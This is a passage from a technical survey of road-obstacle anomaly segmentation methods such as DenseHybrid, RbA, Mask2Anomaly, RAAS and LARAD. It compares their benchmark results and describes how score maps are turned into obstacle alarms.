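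DenseHybrid attaches a small classifier to the features just before the logits. It outputs $P_{out}$, the probability that a pixel is unknown. For the density, the method reads the existing logits as an unnormalised density, $\hat{p} = \sum_c e^{F_c}$. The anomaly score is the logarithm of the ratio of the two:

$$s = \log P_{out} - \log \hat{p} = \log P_{out} + E.$$

Dividing $\hat{p}$ by an unknown constant $Z$ would make it a true density. Nobody can compute $Z$ for large images, but it adds the same amount to every pixel's score and therefore does not change the ranking. It also cancels in training, where the aim is to raise the density of known pixels and lower that of outliers. The loss for a known pixel is

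$$-\log p_y - \log(1 - P_{out}),$$

and for a pasted pixel it is

$$\beta\,\left(-\log P_{out} + \log \hat{p}\right),$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the outliers. The loss for known pixels needs no separate density term, because training the network to pick the correct class already tends to raise that class's logit.

On the FS Lost & Found validation images, the classifier alone had an AP of 42.9% and an FPR95 of 42.1%. The density alone had 60.5% and 7.4%, and combining the two gave 63.8% and 6.1%. Most of the combination's performance therefore comes from the density, although the density also learned from the outliers. Detection was still fairly good at a distance. On Lost and Found, AP fell from 91% for objects 5 to 10 metres away to 82% at 45 to 50 metres, while FPR95 rose from 0.3% to 6.3%. Errors in the depth data prevented measurements beyond 50 metres.

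With Cityscapes as its only source of street images, DenseHybrid had an AP of 80.8% on *RoadObstacle21*, where PEBAL did very poorly, but only 42.1% on *RoadAnomaly21*. Grcić and colleagues got better results, 87.1% on *RoadObstacle21* and 78.0% on *RoadAnomaly21*, with a different network that they also trained on two more collections of driving images, Vistas and WildDash2.

The network takes 60.9 milliseconds, and the added classifier takes another 2.8. The training lowered mean IoU on the simulated StreetHazards images from 65.0% to 63.0%. Grcić and colleagues argue that this understates the loss of accuracy, because a flagged pixel loses its class label. They set the threshold to catch 95% of unknown pixels, counted known pixels flagged by mistake as errors, and found that mean IoU dropped to 45.8%. When the anomaly score was instead maximum softmax probability on the original network,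 it dropped to 35.1%.

### Residual Pattern Learning

All three methods change the network that produces the label map, and their results vary widely from one image set to another. Liu and colleagues designed Residual Pattern Learning to address both problems. They froze the whole segmentation network and trained a branch beside it, which reads features from the middle of the network and computes a correction. The final layers then run twice, once on the original features and once with the correction added. The label map comes from the original features, so mean IoU does not change. The anomaly score is the smoothed energy of the corrected output.

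On ordinary pixels, the loss trains the corrected output to keep the label and the entropy of the original one. On pasted pixels, it is

$$\ell_{out} = \max(-E,\, 0),$$

with a weight of 0.05. For the box pixel this would be 10.03, and it reaches zero once the energy does. Unlike PEBAL's energy loss, it has no thresholds to tune.

A further loss addresses unfamiliar surroundings by comparing feature vectors from street images containing pasted objects with vectors from other street images and from whole COCO photographs. It encourages known pixels to have similar vectors to one another, and does the same for unknown pixels, whichever type of image they come from. On the Road Anomaly photographs, this loss raised AP from 63.0% to 71.6% and lowered FPR95 from 30.7% to 17.7%.

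The combined method had an AP of 85.9% on *RoadObstacle21* and 83.5% on *RoadAnomaly21*, neither clearly different from the AP of entropy maximisation. It was more consistent across datasets, however, because on FS Lost & Found it had an AP of 54.0% and an FPR95 of 2.3%, while entropy maximisation had 30.0% and 35.1%.

Liu and colleagues also trained their branch with PEBAL's losses. On the 30 public images of *RoadObstacle21*, AP rose from about 10% to 84%. PEBAL therefore seems to fail on these roads less because of its losses than because it retrains the last block of the network.

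The branch has 31 million parameters, which add computation to every frame. False alarms depend strongly on the outlier weight. On Cityscapes validation images, with the energy threshold fixed at zero, the branch trained without the contrast loss flagged about 4,400 ordinary pixels per image at a weight of 0.05 and 19,800 at 0.15. With the contrast loss, it flagged about 1,900 at a weight of 0.05.

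### The likelihood-ratio method

Nayal, Shoeb and Güney (2024), in *A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects*, reduced the added part to 788,000 parameters, less than 1% of the network. They built on DINOv2, a large image model trained without labels, whose features retraining could damage. The image model and the segmentation layers stay frozen, and a small module outputs two values for each pixel, $\tilde{p}_{out}$ for unknown and $\tilde{p}_{in}$ for known. The score adds the frozen network's maximum logit:

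$$\text{LLR} = \log \tilde{p}_{out} - \log \tilde{p}_{in} - \max_c F_c.$$

The components are similar to those of DenseHybrid, but the training differs. Nayal and colleagues apply the loss to the final score, LLR, training it to be positive on pasted pixels and negative on known ones. At the box pixel, the frozen network has a maximum logit of 10, so the module has to learn a log-ratio above 10 to make LLR positive. For an object with a maximum logit of 3, a log-ratio just above 3 is enough. Training therefore concentrates on outliers where the frozen network is wrongly confident.

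For a network with an ordinary linear classifier, this score is not strictly a likelihood ratio. The derivation starts from the logarithm of the highest class probability and drops the softmax normaliser because the normaliser does not affect which class is most probable. But the normaliser varies from pixel to pixel, so dropping it changes the ranking of pixels. This probably helps, since the maximum logit keeps information that the softmax removes.

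The version with linear classifiers throughout reached an AP of 94.4% on RoadObstacle21 and 95.6% on RoadAnomaly21, with no loss in mean IoU. Much of the improvement comes from DINOv2. Replacing it with Swin, which was trained on labelled images, as the frozen image model lowered the AP of a closely related version on Road Anomaly from 92.9% to 65.4%. With DINOv2, the older method PEBAL did just as well on the same photographs, its AP rising from 45.1% to 93.0%. On the FS Lost & Found validation images, however, PEBAL with DINOv2 had an AP of 51.1%, against 79.0% for the likelihood-ratio method.

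The table compares the methods' scores, in percent, on hidden test labels. The model in the first DenseHybrid row was trained on street images from Cityscapes only, and the one in the second row was also trained on Vistas and WildDash2.

| Method | *RoadObstacle21*: AP | FPR95 | *RoadAnomaly21*: AP | FPR95 | FS Lost & Found: AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 15.7 | 16.6 | 28.0 | 72.1 | 1.8 | 44.8 |
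| Entropy maximisation | 85.1 | 0.8 | 85.5 | 15.0 | 30.0 | 35.1 |
| PEBAL | 5.0 | 12.7 | 49.1 | 40.8 | 44.2 | 7.6 |
| DenseHybrid | 80.8 | 6.0 | 42.1 | 62.3 | 43.9 | 6.2 |
| DenseHybrid, more street images | 87.1 | 0.2 | 78.0 | 9.8 | – | – |
| Residual Pattern Learning | 85.9 | 0.6 | 83.5 | 11.7 | 54.0 | 2.3 |
| Likelihood ratio | 94.4 | 0.1 | 95.6 | 4.7 | – | – |

### The objection about pasted objects

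These results may overstate how well the networks detect unknown objects. A network could learn what the auxiliary outliers look like and then detect only test objects that resemble them. It could also learn to detect the sharp edges and mismatched lighting created by pasting an object into an image, which real obstacles don't have.

Some of the COCO objects used in training resemble objects in the test sets. Chan and colleagues note that Lost and Found includes dogs, which share visual features with the cats in their COCO images. COCO and the test sets both consist largely of animals and everyday objects, so a good score on the test sets does not show how a network would handle a torn strip of tyre.

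Reliance on pasted edges can explain at most part of the gap between the results on pasted and real objects. PEBAL has an AP of 92.4% on the pasted objects of FS Static but 44.2% on the real ones of FS Lost & Found, and Residual Pattern Learning has 96.0% and 54.0%. Entropy maximisation shows the same gap, at 86.5% and 30.0%, although its training images were whole photographs without any pasted edges. Other causes must therefore contribute, such as the small size of the real obstacles. Residual Pattern Learning also reached 86% on *RoadObstacle21*, where every object really stood on the road and a network that had learned only to find pasted edges would have detected almost nothing.

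Tian and colleagues tested how much the choice of outliers matters by training PEBAL with random subsets of the COCO classes. With a single class, AP on FS Lost & Found averaged 53.6% over six runs, compared with 57.9% for three quarters of the classes. Some of the single classes, such as dining tables and clocks, would hardly ever appear on a road. Using only 5% of the outlier samples lowered AP to 54.3%.

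This is good evidence that the test objects need not resemble the training outliers. It does not rule out the shortcut through edges, because the choice of object would matter just as little to the results of a network that had learned to detect only the traces of pasting. The experiment also covers only the two Fishyscapes sets, not the roads on which PEBAL failed. A more direct control would be to paste ordinary cars and people into the training images in the same way and label them as known, so that an edge no longer indicates an unknown object.

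Before turning to COCO, Chan and colleagues trained the network to maximise entropy on the void regions of Cityscapes, which are already in the photographs and need no pasting. The network got better at finding void objects in Cityscapes, but its AP on Lost and Found fell from 46% to 17%. Its entropy rose on much of the ordinary road as well as on the obstacles. The network had learned to recognise its training examples rather than unfamiliar objects in general, and Chan and colleagues concluded that the void objects were too specific to Cityscapes.

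The images surrounding the outliers also affect detection. Liu and colleagues tested their contrast loss using either street images with pasted objects or whole COCO photographs. On the public images of *RoadAnomaly21*, FPR95 was 21.9% with street images and 9.4% with COCO photographs. On FS Lost & Found, whose streets look more like Cityscapes, the street images did better, with an AP of 67.4% against 56.8%. Using street images as the reference and comparing them with both types of image gave the best results on both sets. Pasting all outliers into Cityscapes therefore seems to make the detector less effective on scenes unlike Cityscapes, though the public part of *RoadAnomaly21* has only ten images.

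### Generated outliers and methods without any

One answer to this objection is to generate the outliers, so that the network can't memorise a fixed set of objects. Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić tried this before DenseHybrid, using a normalising flow, an invertible network that can also serve as a density model. Their first version had an AP of 12.7% on StreetHazards, slightly above the maximum logit's 11.6% and far below DenseHybrid's 30.2%.

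Their later method, NFlowJS, did much better on road obstacles. When all three methods used the same additional street images, its AP on *RoadObstacle21* was 85.6%, compared with 87.1% for DenseHybrid and 88.6% for Residual Pattern Learning. On *RoadAnomaly21*, its AP was 56.9%, compared with 78.0% for DenseHybrid and 90.8% for Residual Pattern Learning. Training with real photographs of objects rather than generated patches thus seems to help little with small objects on a plain road surface, but a great deal with large animals and vehicles in varied scenes. Pasting a generated patch into a photograph also leaves an edge, so generating patches addresses the concern about familiar objects better than the concern about pasting.

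Methods that use no outliers avoid both problems. Nayal and colleagues measured how much worse detection is without outliers when the features stay the same. With DINOv2, a density model of the known classes alone had an AP of 64.8% on Road Anomaly and 15.0% on the FS Lost & Found validation images. Adding the module trained on outliers raised AP to 92.9% and 79.0%, respectively. They also report that PixOOD, which uses DINOv2 without outliers, scores well below outlier-trained methods on SegmentMeIfYouCan.

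A different score can recover part of that loss. On the hidden FS Lost & Found images, the nearest-neighbour method of Galesso and colleagues had an AP about eight points higher than Residual Pattern Learning with its older convolutional network. But at 95% recall, the nearest-neighbour method flagged almost four times as much of the normal scene.

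## Networks that predict whole masks, and features from large pretrained models

A per-pixel classifier classifies each pixel separately, so its anomaly map is often patchy inside an unknown object and bright along the edges of ordinary ones. Since 2022, many detectors have instead used a network, usually Mask2Former, that divides the image into regions and classifies each region as a whole.

### How mask classification works

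Mask2Former labels an image in four steps.

1. A backbone and a decoder compute a feature vector $F(x)$ for each pixel $x$.
2. A second decoder starts from a fixed number of learned vectors called queries, typically 100. It updates each query with information from the image and from the other queries.
3. Each query $n$ produces one mask and one set of class probabilities. The mask value $M_n(x)$ lies between 0 and 1 and indicates how strongly pixel $x$ belongs to the region. The probabilities $P_n$ cover the 19 known classes and an extra option, "no object".
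4. The score of class $k$ at a pixel adds up the contributions of all masks that cover it:

$$L_k(x) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} P_n(k)\, M_n(x).$$

Each pixel gets the label of its highest-scoring class. In training, an algorithm pairs each true region with one query, and the remaining queries learn to output "no object".

Unlike the probabilities from a per-pixel softmax, the scores $L_k$ for the known classes don't have to add up to one. They can all be close to zero, either because no mask covers the pixel or because the mask that covers it belongs to a "no object" query. A pixel with low scores for every known class is therefore a natural candidate for an unknown object.

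Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022) found in *RbA* that each query tends to specialise in one class. When they kept only the specialised query for a class, the network segmented most Cityscapes classes as well as before and did worse only on rare ones such as train, truck and bus. The queries thus behave roughly like separate detectors, each of which can reject a pixel independently.

### RbA on a road pixel and a box pixel

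RbA, short for "rejected by all", adds up the support for the known classes and reverses the sign:

$$\text{RbA}(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{19} \tanh L_k(x).$$

A score near zero means that the network did not match the pixel to any class. The tanh function almost equals its input for small inputs and levels off for larger ones.

For a pixel of plain road, again with invented numbers, the road query has a mask value of 0.98 and gives road a probability of 0.99, so $L_{\text{road}} = 0.97$. The sidewalk query gives $L_{\text{sidewalk}} = 0.02 \times 0.95 = 0.02$. RbA is then $-(0.75 + 0.02) = -0.77$.

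If the road mask has a hole at a pixel on the cardboard box, with a value of only 0.10, the road score there is 0.10 and the sidewalk score is 0.03. A third query covers the box with a mask value of 0.90, but its class probabilities are 95% "no object" and 5% car, so it adds 0.045 for car. RbA is about −0.17, so the box ranks well above the road.

The table also includes a pixel on the edge of a car, where road and car each score 0.5. The last column shows a simpler anomaly score, which is one minus the highest class score.

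| Pixel | Class scores | RbA | 1 − highest class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain road | road 0.97, sidewalk 0.02 | −0.77 | 0.03 |
| Edge of a car | road 0.50, car 0.50 | −0.92 | 0.50 |
| Box | road 0.10, car 0.05, sidewalk 0.03 | −0.17 | 0.90 |

The box gets the highest anomaly score under both methods, but RbA gives the edge a lower score than plain road. Because tanh levels off, two class scores of 0.5 contribute more than a single class score near one. Nayal and colleagues designed RbA to suppress false alarms at edges and in ambiguous background, where several classes typically have weak support.

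The same property can hide an obstacle. An unknown vehicle with scores of 0.3 each for car, truck and bus would have an RbA of −0.87, lower than that of plain road. The method also depends on the road mask having a hole where the box is. If the mask covered the box with a value of 0.98, the box would score −0.77, and no formula based on these outputs could separate it from the road.

### Mask2Anomaly, EAM and UNO

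The simpler score in the last column is the one that Rai, Cermelli and colleagues (2023), in *Mask2Anomaly*, use:

$$s_{\text{M2A}}(x) = 1 - \max_k L_k(x).$$

An unmodified Mask2Former detected anomalies poorly, which Rai and colleagues trace partly to how the network updates its queries. Each query draws information only from pixels inside its own current mask. This speeds up training, but it means that no query may attend to an unknown object in the background. Mask2Anomaly adds a second attention step over the pixels outside the mask. It also trains with pasted objects to widen the gap between known and unknown regions.

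A last step sets the anomaly score to zero wherever the network predicts a background class other than road, such as sky, vegetation or building. This removes many false positives, but it would also erase the score of a box on the road if the network had labelled the box as wall or sidewalk.

According to *Multi-modality Anomaly Segmentation on the Road* (2025), EAM also scores anomalies by the uncertainty of whole masks and uses auxiliary outliers in training. UNO adds an outlier class to the classifier. Its anomaly score combines uncertainty about the known classes with evidence for the outlier class, so an object can score high by fitting no known class or by resembling the training outliers.

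### Results with and without auxiliary outliers

RbA works without auxiliary outliers, but training with them improves it. For the version with outliers, Nayal and colleagues retrained only 0.21% of the network's parameters on pasted COCO objects, and they report no loss of accuracy on the known classes. Yan and Elger list AP and FPR95 for both versions, in percent.

| Image set | Without outliers: AP | FPR95 | With outliers: AP | FPR95 |
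|---|---|---|---|---|
| FS Lost & Found, public images | 61.0 | 10.6 | 70.8 | 6.3 |
| FS Static, public images | 59.1 | 17.7 | 75.5 | 3.5 |
| Road Anomaly | 78.5 | 11.8 | 85.4 | 6.9 |

Even when trained without outliers, RbA has a higher AP on Road Anomaly than Residual Pattern Learning, a per-pixel method that trains with outliers and reaches 71.6%. RbA also has a stronger backbone, so predicting masks may not explain the whole difference.

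*Maskomaly* (2023) uses a trained Mask2Former without modifying it. Its AP on the hidden images of *RoadAnomaly21* is 93.4%, compared with 90.9% for RbA with outliers. However, it relies on a few queries that its developers had found to respond to unusual objects, so the method still depends on some examples of such objects.

Predicting whole masks helps most when the evaluation counts obstacles instead of pixels. On *RoadObstacle21*, the average component $F_1$ is 60.9% for RbA and 69.8% for Mask2Anomaly, compared with 6.3% for maximum softmax probability on a per-pixel network. An unmodified Mask2Former scores 4.8%, so predicting masks is not enough by itself.

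### Alignment with text: VL-Anomaly

An unusual cloud or an oddly coloured tree can cause a false alarm because it looks unlike the training images, even though it is still sky or vegetation. Several recent methods try to suppress such false alarms with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP turns images and texts into vectors, and the vector of a photograph lies close to that of a matching description.

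*Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VL-Anomaly, which adds CLIP to Mask2Anomaly. CLIP computes a text vector for each of the 19 classes from the class name and 16 learned vectors, which replace a hand-written sentence. A small added module learns to move the features of each pixel and each query towards the text vector of the correct class, while the segmentation network and CLIP stay frozen.

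The anomaly score combines three measures of how well a pixel fits class $k$:

$$s = 1 - \max_k \left(0.7\, S^{(k)}_{\text{conf}} + 0.2\, S^{(k)}_{\text{text}} + 0.1\, S^{(k)}_{\text{img}}\right).$$

The first is the network's own class score, and the second is the similarity between the pixel's features and the text vector. The third compares the text vector with the entire image, so it is the same at every pixel and can only indicate which classes are likely to be in the scene.

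He and colleagues report that VL-Anomaly reached 69.5% AP on FS Lost & Found, compared with 46.0% for Mask2Anomaly, but had a worse FPR95 (8.4% compared with 4.4%). The gain in AP may not be real. Yan and Elger list Mask2Anomaly at 69.4% AP and 9.5% FPR95 on the public images, and Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ClimaOoD*, got almost the same result when they ran it themselves. He and colleagues say their comparison uses the public images, but several of the older results they list match those for the hidden test images. If the 46.0% also comes from the hidden images, the text features added almost nothing to AP.

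The results on *RoadAnomaly21* raise the same doubt. AP rises from 88.7% for Mask2Anomaly to 95.1% for VL-Anomaly, and FPR95 falls from 14.6% to 3.5%. For Mask2Anomaly, He and colleagues also report an AuROC (the area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate) of 99.7%. That is impossible with an FPR95 of 14.6%, because recall would not exceed 95% until the false-positive rate reached 14.6%, which limits the area to 99.3%. The figures must come from different images or different runs. On the ten public images, Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Generalize or Detect?*, measured an AP of 94.5% and an FPR95 of 3.3% for Mask2Anomaly, practically the same as VL-Anomaly's results.

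On the small road objects in *RoadObstacle21*, VL-Anomaly has a lower reported AP than Mask2Anomaly (91.0% vs. 93.3%) and a higher FPR95 (0.6% vs. 0.2%). Its component precision is higher (73.4% vs. 70.3%), but its average component $F_1$ is nearly the same (70.1% vs. 69.8%).

On FS Lost & Found, replacing hand-written prompts with learned text vectors raised AP from 64.0% to 69.7%. Aligning only pixels worked about as well as aligning both pixels and queries, but aligning only queries lowered AP to 55.4%. The full method processes 6.7 images per second, compared with 8.3 for the baseline, which adds about 29 milliseconds per image. Most of this slowdown comes from comparing text with the entire image, which lowered FPR95 from 9.2% to 8.4% and left AP almost unchanged. The main limitation, according to He and colleagues, is the hand-set weights, which they adjusted on several datasets.

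### Gaps in the road: RAAS

Yan and Elger's method, RAAS, uses CLIP to check suspicious patches one at a time. It doesn't change the segmentation network, a Mask2Former trained on Cityscapes.

RAAS starts by combining two maps from Maskomaly, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The first map starts at 1 everywhere and drops where a mask with a confident known class covers the pixel. The second is high where any of four particular queries responds. The box pixel from the worked example scores 0.90 in the first map. If none of the four queries responds to it, its combined score is 0.54, compared with 0.02 for plain road.

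One query consistently produces the road mask. RAAS traces the outline of this mask and fills it in to form a road polygon. Any gap in the mask inside this polygon is a possible obstacle.

RAAS crops each gap and uses CLIP to compare the crop with 19 descriptions, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road". If CLIP assigns one of them a probability above 0.8, RAAS treats the gap as a known object. Otherwise, it raises the gap's anomaly score to 0.99.

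With only these 19 descriptions, CLIP has to divide all its probability among them, even for an unfamiliar patch, because its probabilities add up to one. The original network has the same limitation. Yan and Elger therefore tested a version with a few general descriptions, such as "an unexpected object on the road", that an unfamiliar patch could match instead. Adding these descriptions raised AP on FS Lost & Found from 67.4% to 75.0% but made almost no difference on the other sets.

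| Public images | Maskomaly: AP | FPR95 | RAAS: AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FS Lost & Found | 17.2 | 35.7 | 67.4 | 11.2 |
| FS Static | 53.1 | 40.9 | 65.4 | 31.6 |
| *RoadObstacle21* | 88.5 | 2.8 | 93.2 | 0.4 |
| *RoadAnomaly21* | 94.1 | 2.8 | 92.8 | 2.9 |
| Road Anomaly | 73.2 | 28.9 | 75.3 | 28.9 |

The 50-point improvement on FS Lost & Found looks less dramatic beside RbA, which reaches an AP of 61.0% and a slightly lower FPR95 on the same images without training on outliers. RAAS helps with small objects on an otherwise plain road, as its design would suggest, but changes little when unknown objects are large or off the road. All its results come from public images, including only 30 for *RoadObstacle21*.

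The polygon step could miss several kinds of obstacle. A tall object close to the car can extend past the far edge of the road in the image, so it leaves a notch in the road's outline instead of a hole, and filling the outline would not mark it. The step would also miss a box that the road mask covers, because the box leaves no gap. The query numbers are specific to one trained network, so an engineer would have to find them again after every retraining. Yan and Elger call the method lightweight but don't report its running time, which would depend partly on how many patches CLIP has to check.

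### Scene layout: LARAD

A traffic cone is normal beside the road but an obstacle in the middle of a lane. Mu and colleagues argue that training with pasted COCO objects teaches a network to detect unusual textures, so it may miss familiar objects in the wrong place. For LARAD, they made more than 6,000 training images by moving objects from Cityscapes scenes onto the road. People then removed images with floating objects or impossible perspective.

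The detector starts with a frozen mask network built on DINOv2, the large image model also used in the likelihood-ratio method. The first anomaly map is one minus the highest class score. Each patch exchanges information with its neighbours, which helps a small trained branch detect whether a region fits its surroundings. The branch's own queries then draw information only from patches where the anomaly map exceeds 0.1.

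The threshold prevents the new queries from examining an obstacle if the frozen network gives it a high road score. The box pixel with a road score of 0.10 has a value of 0.90 in the first map, so the queries can attend to it. If the frozen network gives the box a road score of 0.97, the value is only 0.03 and the queries cannot attend to that patch.

LARAD has an AP of 96.6% and an FPR95 of 2.5% on the hidden images of *RoadAnomaly21*, and 90.6% and 0.07% on *RoadObstacle21*. On FS Lost & Found, its AP is 77.8% and its FPR95 is 11.6%. Mu and colleagues attribute the weaker result to that set's many very small, isolated obstacles, to which a method based on scene layout is less sensitive. The failure cases they show include false positives on a carriage and on distant mountains, whose texture and layout did not appear in the training scenes.

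Adding the moved objects raised AP on Road Anomaly from 92.1% to 94.1%, and removing the exchange between neighbouring patches lowered it to 92.3%. These results support the design, but the test images mostly show animals and other foreign objects. None of the experiments separately measures how often LARAD detects a cone or bin in a lane, the case that motivated it.

LARAD takes 73 milliseconds per image on an RTX 4090. A vehicle at 100 km/h travels 2 metres in that time. Mu and colleagues list 183 milliseconds for RbA and 277 for S2M, a method that passes suspicious regions to a second large model. Those times come from different graphics cards, so they are only roughly comparable.

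### Best published results in late 2026

The table gives results on the hidden SegmentMeIfYouCan images, taken from the methods' own papers or from comparisons by Gao and colleagues and Mu and colleagues. MultiShiftSeg, by Gao and colleagues, trains Mask2Former on generated street images in which both the objects and the look of the scene vary. OoDDINO, from 2025, is another method that sends suspicious regions to additional large models.

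| Method | Network or features | *RoadObstacle21*: AP | FPR95 | *RoadAnomaly21*: AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | Mask2Former, Swin | 91.8 | 0.5 | 90.9 | 11.6 |
| Mask2Anomaly | Mask2Former, ResNet-50 | 93.3 | 0.2 | 88.7 | 14.6 |
| EAM | Mask2Former, Swin | 92.9 | 0.5 | 93.8 | 4.1 |
| UNO | Mask2Former | 93.2 | 0.2 | 96.3 | 2.0 |
| MultiShiftSeg | Mask2Former, ResNet-50 | 95.3 | 0.07 | 91.9 | 7.9 |
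| Likelihood ratio | DINOv2, per pixel | 94.4 | 0.1 | 95.6 | 4.7 |
| OoDDINO | several large models | 94.5 | 0.05 | 85.6 | 7.7 |
| PixOOD | DINOv2, per pixel | 88.9 | 0.3 | 68.9 | 54.3 |
| LARAD | masks on DINOv2 | 90.6 | 0.07 | 96.6 | 2.5 |

MultiShiftSeg has the highest AP on *RoadObstacle21* and OoDDINO has the lowest FPR95, but the top three methods are within a point of each other in AP, which is too small a difference to rank them on a test set of this size. The progress since 2021 is much clearer. At the best early method's FPR95 of 0.8%, 27% of the flagged pixels belong to obstacles, compared with about 80% at the more recent FPR95 of 0.07%.

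Liu and colleagues report a higher AP for RbA on *RoadObstacle21*, 98.4%, in their ClimaOoD tests, but this is not comparable with results on the hidden images. They probably used the 30 public images, because their result for Residual Pattern Learning is almost identical to its known result on those. UNO had an AP of only 80.1% in the same tests, although it beats RbA on the hidden images, so 30 images are evidently too few to choose between these methods.

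On FS Lost & Found, the highest AP is 93.6%, with an FPR95 of 0.5%, which Mu and colleagues list for PixOOD. Their list appears to mix results from public and hidden images, so it does not establish that PixOOD leads on the hidden set. On FS Static, the best figures are LARAD's own, an AP of 98.0% and an FPR95 of 0.04%, which Mu and colleagues present as results on public data.

### Score, architecture or pretraining

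Gao and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the architecture. They applied their training method to DeepLabv3+, which classifies individual pixels, and to Mask2Former. Switching to Mask2Former raised AP from 90.7% to 95.3% on RoadObstacle21 and from 74.6% to 90.2% on Road Anomaly. Predicting masks therefore seems to help, especially in varied scenes. The comparison is imperfect because the two versions also use different backbones and anomaly scores.

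Training matters about as much. With the same Mask2Former architecture and ResNet-50 backbone as Mask2Anomaly, Gao and colleagues raised AP on Road Anomaly from 79.7% to 90.2%. About half of the gain came from the generated images and half from the training procedure. The generated images alone worsened FPR95 from 13.5% to 22.4%, but adding the new training procedure lowered it to 7.5%.

The score formula seems to matter less once a network has been trained with outliers. Nayal and colleagues found that switching to mask classification also improved results with older scores, such as the maximum logit and energy, although RbA did best.

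Features from large pretrained models can work about as well as mask prediction. On RoadObstacle21, the likelihood-ratio method reaches an AP of 94.4% with DINOv2 and no mask prediction, almost the same as MultiShiftSeg, which predicts masks and has a much smaller backbone. LARAD combines mask prediction with DINOv2 but has a lower AP on that set, so the gains do not simply add up. Pretraining can matter more than the choice of method on the varied photographs of Road Anomaly, where DINOv2 roughly doubled the AP of PEBAL. For small objects on a plain road, a modest backbone with careful training could do about as well as a large pretrained model.

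### Whether a pretrained model has already seen the objects

An object without a Cityscapes class may still have appeared in the images used for pretraining. CLIP's 400 million internet images surely include dogs, sofas and cardboard boxes. The photographs in *RoadAnomaly21* also came from the web, so some test images could be in a pretraining collection. Smaller networks have a milder version of this problem, because their backbones usually start from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that includes crates and many breeds of dog.

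Prior exposure to an image could make the task easier, because a model that already has distinct features for dogs is less prone to feature collapse when a dog appears on the road. This is still different from training on the test labels, since CLIP and DINOv2 were not trained on labels showing which pixels were anomalies.

Having seen common obstacles such as dogs and boxes in pretraining is a real advantage rather than a flaw in the test, because the same features will help detect them on actual roads. The results are harder to extrapolate to rarer objects, because none of these papers groups its results by how often an object appears in the pretraining images. Grouping them this way, or testing with purpose-built objects that resemble nothing on the web, would show how much performance depends on having seen similar objects in pretraining.

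PixOOD's scores hint that familiarity with web images alone does not explain the results. Its AP with DINOv2 features is 68.9% on the web photographs of *RoadAnomaly21* but 88.9% on *RoadObstacle21*, whose objects researchers placed on the road and photographed themselves. If familiarity were decisive, the features should work best on the web photographs.

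## Turning a score map into an alarm

Even the best recent networks flag some empty road as obstacles. An FPR95 of 0.07%, among the lowest on *RoadObstacle21*, means about 570 wrongly flagged pixels in an average image. A planner cannot act on scattered pixels, so further software must reduce the score map to a few regions worth braking or steering for. The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Restrict the map to the road.
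2. Flag every pixel whose anomaly score reaches a threshold, set in advance on driving that played no part in training.
3. Group flagged pixels that touch into components.
4. Drop components that are too small, or let a trained classifier decide which to keep.
5. Raise an alarm only if a component persists over several frames.

Each step removes false alarms, but each can also remove a real obstacle.

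### Restricting the map to the road

High scores on trees, clouds, house fronts and most unfamiliar objects beside the road are irrelevant to the planner. In one image from Chan and colleagues, the network flags a rubbish bin, but they exclude it from their evaluation because it is outside the road area.

This step can remove a large share of the detections. Rai, Karthik and colleagues (*Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*, 2025) built a test set from Apolloscape, a collection of driving video from China. They found traffic cones, poles, tricycles or dustbins in 51,865 of its frames. Only 12,480 remained after they dropped every object whose centre was not on the road. The drawback of such a rule is that a dog on the pavement raises no alarm until it steps into the lane.

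The simplest way to find the road is to use the network's own labels, but keeping anomaly scores only where the label is road can delete an obstacle's score. The cardboard box from the earlier example keeps its score only if the network labels it as road. If the network labels it as wall, the box becomes a hole in the predicted road and its score is deleted, however high.

Filling the holes in the predicted road, as RAAS does, puts the box back inside the road area, unless the box touches the road's edge and leaves a notch in the outline instead of a hole. The software can draw a smooth road edge across the notch, but the outline will then include some pavement and parked cars, which will cause false alarms. *RoadObstacle21* does not test this step because it provides the true road outline.

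The software should also report any region inside the filled outline that has a label other than road, whatever its anomaly score, so that it does not miss obstacles of known classes.

### Choosing the threshold on held-out driving

A lower threshold catches more obstacles but causes more false alarms. Chan and colleagues measured this trade-off on Lost and Found with their entropy-maximisation network. Raising the threshold from 30% to 70% of the maximum entropy cut false regions from 8,068 to 135 but increased missed obstacles from 191 to 879.

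The benchmark's default threshold, which maximises pixel-level $F_1$ on the test labels, is not always the best one for regions. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan and colleagues compared it with the threshold that maximises component $F_1$. The two gave similar component $F_1$ for most methods, but the default's score was 4.1 points lower for maximum softmax probability on *RoadObstacle21* and 2.8 points lower for entropy maximisation on *RoadAnomaly21*.

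An engineer can instead start from the highest acceptable number of false alarms. This requires recordings of ordinary driving without obstacles, made with the same cameras on the same kinds of road and kept out of training. The engineer runs the whole procedure on them and picks the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms within the limit. The engineer then uses separate recordings with obstacles to measure how many obstacles the system detects at that threshold. If it detects too few, the score itself has to improve, because a lower threshold would cause too many false alarms.

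The recordings have to match later use. A threshold from daytime drives may cause far more false alarms at night, for example.

### Grouping pixels and dropping small groups

Grouping turns flagged pixels into regions that the planner can avoid. It works badly when the score is uneven inside an object. A box of 300 flagged pixels might break into seven fragments of about 43 pixels each, and a filter that removes regions under 50 pixels would delete the whole box. Bridging small gaps before filtering prevents this, but it also joins specks of noise into regions large enough to pass the filter.

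UGainS, the best method in the OoDIS tests, avoids fragments by using the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large general segmentation network. UGainS picks points in the high-scoring areas of an RbA map, and SAM outlines an object around each one. The outlines are better, but there are too many. Nekrasov and colleagues deliberately set low confidence limits to get many predictions, and counted 12.4 per image, compared with about 2.2 labelled objects. A stricter limit reduces detections. Average recall for bounding boxes fell from 39% with the ten most confident predictions per image to 15% with only one, partly because many images contain several objects.

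The size filter is crude but effective. Chan and colleagues report component counts for entropy maximisation with and without it, at an overlap cut-off of 0.5:

| Image set | Smallest component kept | False regions without filter | With filter | Missed without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RoadObstacle21*, 388 obstacles | 50 pixels | 758 | 158 | 177 | 177 |
| Lost and Found, 1,709 obstacles | 50 pixels | 2,813 | 598 | 778 | 781 |
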